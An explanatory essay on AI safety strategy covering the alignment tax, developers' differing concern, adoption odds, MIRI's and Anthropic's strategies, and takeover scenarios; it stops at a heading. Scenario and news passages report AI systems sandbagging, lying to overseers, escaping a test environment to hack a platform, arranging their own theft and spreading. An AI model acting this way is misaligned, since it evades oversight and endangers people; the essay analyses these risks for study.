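# What happens to safety-focused AI projects when the leading developers do not share their concern

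## What is the situation, and what does "not sharing the concern" mean?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Some of the people who do this work belong to small groups that do not train large AI systems. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and their leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is. A safety group may therefore solve a problem but find that the company that needs the solution does not want it, or wants it but considers it too expensive.

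The developer's opinion matters because the developer makes the choices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists some of them: how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing or required to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei faces these choices himself as the head of Anthropic, one of the leading companies.

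Four terms come up constantly in this debate.

**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more able than they are. Developers shape their systems largely by rewarding behaviour, and the behaviour they reward may not be what they want. In the same way, a school that pays its teachers by exam results may get teachers who drill old exam papers. The hard part is aligning a system that is more able than people. A head teacher can notice the drilling, but it is much less clear who can check the work of a system that is better than every checker.

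A **capability leader** is a developer whose AI systems are currently the most capable or within a few months of the most capable. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their order keeps changing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three released new flagship models within ten days of each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's newest model scored 65 on an independent index, and a Google slide described by the programmer Simon Willison lists Google's two best models at 61 and 60. The heads of all three companies call the danger from AI serious, but they disagree about how serious it is and what to do about it.

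**Safety theory** is knowledge of how to build aligned AI, from mathematical results to training methods. It is similar to the knowledge that lets civil engineers work out whether a bridge will hold before any traffic crosses it. The people who develop safety theory may not be the people who build the AI, and that separation causes most of the trouble when the leading developers do not share the concern about safety.

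The **alignment tax** is the extra time and money needed, or the performance lost, when developers build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Similarly, a restaurant that checks the temperature of every delivery spends money on thermometers and staff time, and serves dinner a little later. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to build the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who popularised the term, saw two ways to deal with anything in between, which were to find developers willing to accept the tax or to reduce it.

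In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the burden of aligning a model into three parts. The first is lost performance, measured by how much extra computing an aligned model needs, on each use, to match an unaligned model's score on a task. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The second is development. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. The third is delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

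Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the rivals were more widely used. Leike adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

### Two uses for safety theory

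The clearest early statement of the purpose of safety theory came from a critic, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking him to look at the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend it, but he set out its reasoning as he understood it before giving his objections.

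The argument runs roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to maximise its score. Humans will not be able to stop it. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things such a rule could score highly, so unless the builders take great care, the machine will pursue something else and more or less wipe out humanity in the process. Somebody therefore needs to work out beforehand how to give the machine a rule that people could live with. The institute called this knowledge "Friendliness theory". Whoever develops it can use it to build a safe machine, or give it to others who are building such machines so that theirs are more likely to be safe.

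Karnofsky was not convinced. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the institute built its machine on a theory that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He also doubted that a builder rushing to gain power would use a theory that slowed the project down. He hoped instead for AI that works like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

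Some of the arguments on both sides are now out of date. Developers have moved beyond tools like Google Maps and now sell systems that write and run code and take long series of actions by themselves. A fixed scoring rule written in advance is also a poor description of how companies train language models. But a group that knows how to make AI safe and does not build the most capable AI still faces the same choice between becoming the leader and getting the leader to listen. People still dispute whether a safety group should try to build first, and whether a leader would adopt someone else's solution.

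### Three ways of not sharing the concern

An unconcerned leader is a capability leader that denies the danger, thinks it is easy to solve, or will not make sacrifices to reduce it. Simple arithmetic shows why it would be a mistake to treat these as one attitude.

Suppose a safety method costs a company T, a catastrophe would cost it L, and the company believes the method lowers the chance of catastrophe by d. A company that simply weighs costs against benefits will adopt the method when d × L is larger than T. A company that denies the danger sets d at zero because it sees no catastrophe to prevent. One that trusts its usual methods also sets d near zero, because it thinks it has already dealt with the problem. A worried company may think d is large if every developer adopts the method but small if it does so alone, because a rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

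*Denying the danger.* Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, made the narrower claim that there is a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (TimesLIVE, 2026). Neither runs one of the leading AI developers.

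Making a safety method cheaper does little to persuade a developer who does not share the concern. The method has to cost nothing or improve the product. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so even a company with no safety worries would have wanted to use InstructGPT's training method. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such methods "windfalls" and treats companies as choosing among the costs and gains they know about. On that view, an outsider can influence a company by changing those costs and gains or what the company knows about them.

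AI companies were easier to persuade when they did not know about the concern. In the phone conversation published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the issue. Someone who has never heard an argument may accept it, but someone who has heard it for fifteen years and rejects it probably needs to see something happen, and even that may not be enough. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had grown more relaxed about AI risk by mid-2025 but said after the incident that it might be time to slow down. LeCun, however, still had no concerns in October.

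*Trusting the usual methods.* Mark Zuckerberg of Meta comes closest to this position. He wrote in September 2026 that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safe training requires, and can take its own steps to ensure it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he pointed to the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. Liability gives carmakers a good reason to fit brakes, but it is a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no court to hear a claim or no company able to pay it.

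The central disagreement is a technical one about whether today's methods will keep working as models improve. Leike expected them to stop working at some point, because people train current models by judging their answers, and people will struggle to judge answers to questions that are too hard for them. A leading developer that disagrees should change its mind if the method it relies on fails in a system like its own. General warnings will not persuade it, since it already agrees that safety matters.

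That agreement can itself be a problem. In the comments under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 series on strategy, one participant said that getting AI developers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle. Another replied that developers who think a few guidelines will deal with the issue may be worse off than those who haven't noticed it, because they consider it settled. The reply looks stronger now that almost every large developer admits there are safety issues, since how much any of them will spend on those issues is still unsettled.

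Some companies are worried but feel unable to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They can still be called unconcerned, judging by what they do. Anthropic is the obvious case. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a looser policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that the strongest safeguards it had planned might be impossible without collective action. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND had described the level of security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the new policy warning that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

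Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that meeting the old policy's higher standards in time would have required a pause or something close to one, potentially for years. He thought this was a bad idea for Anthropic on the merits. He thought it might make sense if the other developers could be relied on to do the same, but he did not find that plausible.

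A cheaper method could move a leader in this position, and so could good reason to believe that its rivals will pay too. More evidence of danger adds little by itself, since the company is already worried. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that says "we cannot afford it" means it, because a company that simply preferred not to pay would say the same. One partial test is how the company responds when others offer to share the burden. In September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea, which required little of them, and Zuckerberg did not support it.

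### Three places to do safety work

A safety-focused project is a group whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, whether or not it builds such AI. The group's position determines which of Karnofsky's two uses is open to it.

The Singularity Institute was a *theory group outside the companies*. In 2011 Tallinn knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted. A theory group can work on problems that no product needs solved yet, and it has no customers to answer to. But it does not train leading systems, so its results matter only if someone else applies them or it becomes a developer itself.

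Anthropic, which its founders left OpenAI to start in 2021, is a *company that competes at the frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety. Amodei took part in the 2011 conversation with Tallinn, and said then that talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it might not apply to whatever actually happened. Someone who thinks that has a good reason to want real systems to study. A company of this kind can apply its own safety work without asking anyone. But it also pays the alignment tax out of its own revenue while competing with other developers, which is how a safety-focused project can also become a worried leader that feels unable to pay, and Anthropic is both.

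The remaining possibility is *a few concerned staff inside a leading company* that has other priorities. They know how the company trains its models, and they can apply a method from outside without first persuading a stranger to read about it. But they don't have the final say on how much to spend or when to release. They can also leave. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* describes a growing exodus of safety-focused scientists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of them, Josh Engels, left Google DeepMind in August 2026, saying that nobody knows how to make AI systems safe enough to trust with building their successors.

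## Which outcomes are possible?

Several things have to go right before a safety group's work protects anyone, and things can also turn out well without it. Three questions separate the possible endings. Does anyone stop the development of very capable AI? If nobody does, who builds it first? And if an unconcerned leader builds it first, what has that leader done with the safety group's work by then? The answers form a tree with six endings:

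- Development halts, for a while or for good.
- A safety-focused project builds the most capable AI first and uses its own methods.
- An unconcerned leader builds first, but adopts the safety group's method in time.
- An unconcerned leader builds first and adopts the method only in part, or applies it wrongly.
- An unconcerned leader builds first and ignores the method, and its own methods are good enough.
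- An unconcerned leader builds first and ignores the method, and its own methods fail.

Some of these outcomes are not final. If a halt ends, developers face the same questions again, with more safety theory available and perhaps with different leaders. A careful project that builds first still has competitors. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews with 17 safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, Adam Gleave called it an open question whether one reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

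If a company adopts only part of a safety method, that may be enough if the problem is mild. But it may also remove the symptoms that would have warned the company, just as a painkiller can relieve the pain of appendicitis for a few hours without treating it.

### The odds of adoption

Suppose that nobody halts development and the unconcerned leader builds first. Four things have to happen for an outside method to help. The theory has to be ready in time, the leader has to accept that it needs the theory, it has to pay the alignment tax, and its engineers have to apply the method correctly. The chance of all four is a product:

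P(adoption works) = P(ready) × P(accepts, given ready) × P(pays, given ready and accepts) × P(applies correctly, given all the rest)

Suppose the chances are 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 (these numbers are invented). Each stage is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, but the product is 0.105, or about one in ten.

The leader's own methods might also be good enough. If the chance of that is 30%, outside help matters only in the other 70% of cases, and the total chance that the leader's AI ends up under control is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.105, or about 37%.

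If these odds held across 2,000 worlds, the leader's own methods would work in 600 of them. Of the other 1,400, the theory isn't ready in 700, the leader sees no need for it in 280, refuses to accept the burden of using it in 210, and applies it badly in 63. The safety group's work makes the difference in the remaining 147.

Changing one number at a time shows where improvement would help most.

| Change to the example | Total chance of success |
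|---|---|
| No change | 37% |
| The theory is certain to be ready | 45% |
| The leader is certain to accept that it needs the theory | 42% |
| The leader is certain to pay | 45% |
| The leader is certain to apply the method correctly | 41% |
| All four adoption chances rise by 10 points | 44% |
| The chance that the leader's own methods suffice rises from 30% to 40% | 46% |

With these numbers, the odds would still be worse than even after a safety group finished its entire technical programme, because the leader's behaviour would not have changed. A ten-point improvement in the leader's own methods helps slightly more than complete success at any one stage of adoption. It helps immediately, while improving one stage of adoption helps only if the other three also go well.

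That doesn't mean everyone should work on the 30%. That number depends partly on how hard alignment is, which a safety group can find out but can't change, and partly on how good the leader's ordinary methods are. Outsiders can improve those methods with windfalls, which even an unconcerned leader has reason to adopt.

### Where the multiplication misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012, warns about multiplying probabilities like this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 US presidential race. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

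Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later hurdles without imagining how his view of Trump would change after the earlier wins. The remedy, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had already happened.

The same mistake is easy to make when estimating whether the leader would pay for the method. Suppose someone puts that chance at 50%, without assuming that the leader sees a need for the method. A leader that sees no need will hardly ever pay, so nearly all of that 50% must come from the 60% of cases in which the leader does see the need. Within those cases, the chance of paying is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 therefore counts the leader's reluctance twice. Using 83% instead raises the adoption chance from 0.105 to 0.175, and the total from 37% to 42%.

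The stages also don't all have to happen. A leading developer might adopt a method it sees no need for because customers like the result or the law requires it. Leaving out such routes makes the overall estimate too low. Splitting a stage into smaller steps and giving each a cautious probability has the same effect. Three steps at 80% each multiply to 51%, although the same person might have given the whole stage 70%.

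A more serious problem is that the example uses the same 0.105 chance of adoption whether or not the leader's own methods work. If they fail, alignment is probably hard, so outside theory is less likely to be ready and probably more burdensome to use. If the chances of "ready" and "pays" both fall to 0.3 in those cases, the adoption chance is about 0.04 and the total is 33%. The safety group's work then adds less than three points, compared with seven in the original example.

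But failure can also persuade people. If the leader's methods first fail in a small but obvious way, the chance that the leader accepts the need might rise to 0.9 and the chance that it pays to 0.8, which brings the total to 48%. The gap between 33% and 48% comes largely from whether a leader using the wrong methods gets a warning that it believes, and the published scenarios differ on that too.

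### What published scenarios assume about the leader

The outcome of a scenario often depends on the leading developer's attitude to safety, but scenario writers usually sort their scenarios by other factors. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, sorts five scenarios by how fast AI improves and whether a single developer dominates.

In 2022 a group of safety researchers sketched six ways the arrival of transformative AI could go well. In one, alignment is easy, so the leading developer's views on safety hardly matter. In another, governments give companies strong reasons to put safety first. In a third, companies spend nothing on problems that don't affect their products, until a finance firm's AI causes a huge stock market crash and the public demands strict rules. In a fourth, the US and China cooperate, and in a fifth, a government project gets so far ahead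 that it has time to be careful.

The remaining story is the closest to voluntary adoption. In it, the first transformative AI happens to be fairly well aligned, safety researchers persuade its operators to use it for alignment research, and the resulting methods impose so little burden that most developers adopt them. The group thought this unlikely because it requires both luck and a strategy to stop everyone else from deploying unaligned AI.

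None of the six success stories has a leading developer that remains unconcerned yet adopts someone else's method despite a large alignment tax. In each one, the tax is tiny, a government intervenes, or the developer already cares about safety. Since all six were attempts to imagine success, the omission suggests that a plausible story of that kind is hard to find.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which the leading developer wavers over safety. The company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. The safety team finds signs that the model is working against the company. For example, adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it had been holding back. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model. The company's leaders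 are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The company retrains the model a little and edits its written rules. The warning signs disappear, but the model is still misaligned and is now more careful. It then designs a successor that serves its own goals instead of the company's, and humanity eventually dies out. This is the worst case in the partial adoption branch, because the fixes convince the leaders that they have dealt with the problem.

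In the other ending, two committee members change sides and the vote is 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Then they build Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the alignment tax is more than two thirds of the speed-up, and OpenBrain loses its lead. To offset this, the US government makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

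In this version the leader does listen, but it takes a leak to the *New York Times*, a public outcry and a great deal of government help. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't recommend this ending as a plan. The story gives a realistic picture of the evidence a leader might have when it decides, which is a handful of odd test results that each have an innocent explanation. However, a story can't be used to estimate how likely adoption is.

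*AI 2027* put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. By early 2026 the real race looked closer, and a follow-up scenario, written with the same team's help, put two American rivals, Elaris and NeuroMorph, just one month behind. The three companies are not equally careful. OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for safety. NeuroMorph raises its share from 4% to 9% after its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable to protect its reputation for reliability, and falls behind as a result.

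Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's safety research in its own models, and the two companies merge. The government eventually shuts down Agent-4 at OpenBrain and backs the careful company, which regains the lead. But Agent-4 has already arranged for Chinese hackers to steal it, and it later spreads to more than a dozen countries. Agent-4 and a Chinese AI gather enough weapons to bargain with and end up with three quarters of the resources of outer space.

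The follow-up shows that the simple tree is incomplete, because it has only one leader making one choice. Persuading that leader is not enough if a careless developer is a month behind. If three developers could each build a dangerous system, all three have to use a method that works. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, all three would succeed only 51% of the time. The chances would probably rise and fall together, though, since developers copy each other and face the same laws.

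Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, is more optimistic about the leader's own methods in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks current models suffer from "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat on its task or break obvious rules to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated plan. If that's true, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other, because the monitor and the model it watches have no shared agenda to collude over. Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories of sudden takeover, but he considers it less likely than he might once have, and he would expect warning signs if the world were heading that way.

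He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, since it would be a strange coincidence for it to stay exactly level. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each generation had 20% less misalignment than the one before, about a tenth of the original amount would be left after ten generations, whereas if each had 20% more, there would be about six times as much.

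Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and thinks this will take execution and investment more than new discoveries. In terms of the adoption chain, he believes most of the theory is ready, and the open questions are whether companies will pay for the work and do it properly. Someone who thinks alignment still needs a breakthrough will think a leading developer with this view trusts its usual methods too much.

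The part about warning signs is easier to check against events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was certainly a warning sign. But Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and a warning is much less useful if the developer is not the first to notice it.

Barak also describes bad endings in which alignment may not be the main problem. If advanced AI turns out badly, his best guess is a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his scenario, job losses turn the public against AI, data centre construction slows, and computing power goes to the richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the US government restricts new models to the companies' own research and to national security. China starts a secret programme in response, and people on one side eventually decide to strike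 first. Misaligned AI plays only a small part, when one or two of the companies' internal systems act in the outside world without permission. A reader of the six success stories from 2022 made a similar objection, asking what happens if bad actors build the first aligned system. So the 37% in the example is only the chance that people keep control of the leader's AI, which is not enough to ensure a good future.

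The leading developer's opinion matters least if governments halt or slow development for everyone. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, now recommends a version of this. In its *AI 2040*, the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped to write both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would pause when AI roughly matches top human experts and have that AI work on alignment inside guarded data centres. He argues against pausing indefinitely because the agreement might collapse, about 1.5% of existing chips might be in hidden facilities, and cheaper hardware would eventually let many more people build dangerous AI.

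In the worked example, extra time alone helps fairly little. If a delay raised the chance that the theory is ready from 0.5 to 0.9, the total would rise from 37% to 43%. If it also raised the chance that the leader accepts the burden of applying it to 0.9, the total would be 54%. The second increase is plausible under Plan A, because every developer would face the same limit and a careful company would lose nothing to its rivals.

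Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field. Barak thinks a verified pause should be among the options, and that the most convincing argument for one is that it would let safety research catch up. But he warns that the details could undermine a pause. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended.

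## Can a safety-focused project take the lead itself?

A safety group that can't rely on persuading the leader could try to become the leader. MIRI, the institute that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012, hoped to finish its theory and, if nobody else would build the AI properly, to build it too. In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who shared the institute's worries, argued on the forum LessWrong that MIRI would probably lose the race to build AI.

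Fox and Sotala expected a team that doesn't insist on safety to finish before one that has to complete a theory first, because it can use any rough technique that works. They wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. A 40% chance of building a design that is 40% likely to be safe gives a 16% chance of a safe system, which is better than a 10% chance of building a fully safe design.

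This sum leaves out the possibility that the safety project loses and the rival's AI turns out to be safe anyway. The worked example in the previous section put the chance of a rival's AI being safe at 30%. Including this gives 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.34 for the rough design and 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 for the careful one, so the careful design is now slightly better. The rough design gains little because it replaces a rival's AI that is 30% likely to be safe with one that is 40% likely to be safe. It is the better choice only if the rival's chance is below 20%. A hurried safety project is therefore worth having only if its rivals are much less likely to build safe AI, and people still argue about whether this is true in Anthropic's case.

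### Small risks that add up

Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He expected an advanced AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code a huge number of times. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. With a risk of one in a million per rewrite, the results are:

| Number of rewrites | Chance that the goals survive |
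|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 1 billion | Effectively zero (434 zeros after the decimal point) |

Yudkowsky did not promise that his own approach would be perfectly safe. He thought that a design would almost certainly fail unless it removed the repeated risk, for example by proving that each rewrite preserves the system's goals. Someone who settles for rough safety may never examine the design closely enough to notice this. In that case the comparison is between 0.4 × 0 for the faster project and 0.10 for the slow one, so the slow project is the better bet despite its poor odds.

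The reply depends on three assumptions. The first is that the risk of each rewrite is independent of the others. If the danger lies in the original design instead, a good design survives every rewrite and a bad one fails, so 40% could be a reasonable estimate after all. The second is that the risk per rewrite stays roughly constant. If it starts at one in a million and each rewrite is 0.1% less risky than the one before, the total risk never exceeds about one in a thousand, however many rewrites there are. The third is that nobody repairs the damage. If each rewrite carries a one-in-a-million risk but people catch and undo 999 of every 1,000 corruptions, the chance of surviving a billion rewrites is 37% instead of almost none, though an AI with corrupted goals might try to prevent the repair.

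The overall risk also depends on the number of steps. Companies currently train a new model every few weeks or months, and people take part in the process. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, the company now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. That allows at most 26 generations a year. If each had a 1% chance of going wrong (an invented figure), the chance of getting through a year without a failure would be 77%. Nobody should be comfortable with those odds, but failure would be far from certain. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to worry about risks that recur and go uncorrected, but it doesn't show that every rough design is bound to fail.

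### What happened to the theory programme

Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring better morals. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising in late 2002 that his early designs, as far as they made sense at all, would have been disastrous. He concluded that even the best available project can kill everyone, and that he should not proceed until he knew that doing so was safe.

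A commenter, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg, also thought this was risky. The commenter expected safety theory to take longer to develop than the first powerful AI, so a project that finished the theory before starting to build was unlikely to be first. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later.

In 2013, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back on public outreach and turned to mathematics. Its Agent Foundations programme studied questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In 2017 MIRI added a more practical programme to look for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that companies use to train neural networks.

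*2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as saying that the institute's attempt to replace the foundations of AI had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI also had far less money than the organisations scaling up existing AI. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before.

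A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The Agent Foundations concepts are a real achievement, but they don't amount to a design that anyone could build.

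MIRI had also kept most of its new results private since 2018, partly because insights into alignment might help others build more capable AI. Secrecy makes sense for a group that intends to build the AI itself, but it is a serious handicap for one that needs somebody else to use its work, as MIRI turned out to. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) put policy and communications ahead of research, and MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.

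This is evidence against finishing the theory before building. It is weaker evidence about whether safety theory is possible, since one small group tried a few approaches and couldn't tell why the biggest one failed.

### Trying to stay out of the market

In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. To avoid commercial pressure, they planned to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before it was ready. Investors gave the company about $3 billion within a year.

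That sum is large for a company with nothing to sell but small compared with what the leading developers spend, and they can use revenue from sales to pay for more computing power. A company without customers also learns less about how its systems fail. Gross left in 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company. That November, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, because development could take a long time and because it is useful for people to see powerful AI at work. The company had still not released a model, so outsiders could not judge whether its methods were safer.

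Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million. LawZero is working on "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate the risk of another AI's planned action and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero isn't trying to build the most capable agent, so it can succeed without taking the lead, but only if the leading developers use what it makes.

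### Anthropic's case for competing

Anthropic is the only one of these projects that reached the frontier, and it used the same basic methods as its rivals. Some of its founders had helped develop those methods. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several future founders worked on the 2020 study of scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and larger networks.

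So Fox and Sotala were right about how a safety-focused project could take the lead. They were also right that it would have to accept imperfect safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to develop one, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

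Amodei's justification for Anthropic competing is that it can change what other developers do. He explicitly rejects the reading of the "race to the top" in which the company must build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. For example, when recruits accept an offer because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

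This is plausible, since the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence comes from the person recruiting them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company values. The other companies would then get a false idea of what matters to recruits.

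Anthropic also wants to study the most capable models. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. MIRI's experience gives this argument some support. But it is an argument for access to the best models, which outside researchers could have without starting another company to build them.

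The best example of Anthropic setting a standard is from September 2026. In an essay published on September 12, Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), posted the same day, quotes Altman's reply that this was "a great idea" and that OpenAI would do the same.

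The promise to meet the standard spread within hours, but the companies apparently found it difficult to keep. By December, Mowshowitz thought that they were doing good things with evaluators but not giving the evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an older argument, from a post by Scott Alexander, for having a careful company in the race: if safety advocates criticise people for building AI, the most careful companies will listen and the reckless ones will build it first. This works only if the careful company doesn't speed up the reckless ones. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others along with more force, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz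 asks why Anthropic then needs to be in front.

### When should a careful leader spend its lead?

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, tried to answer this question in a January 2025 plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Magma increases its capabilities aggressively until AI substantially speeds up AI research. Until then, most of its safety effort goes into warning people about the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and protecting its models from theft.

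After that point, Magma tries either to hand safety research over to AI systems that it has good reason to trust or to help bring about a long, coordinated pause. If it can do neither, it gives up its place at the frontier. The plan calls for using up a lead at the right moment, so readers can ask whether a real company is doing so.

According to Amodei, the moment has come. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but has since put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it can strengthen security and alignment first. Earlier in the year, it held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model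 lead" as a result.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the training run starts. The complaint is fair, but the post also notes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also quotes the prospectus as warning investors that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors. The delay probably happened, but six weeks is much easier to give up than a place at the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

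### Zarkesh's letter

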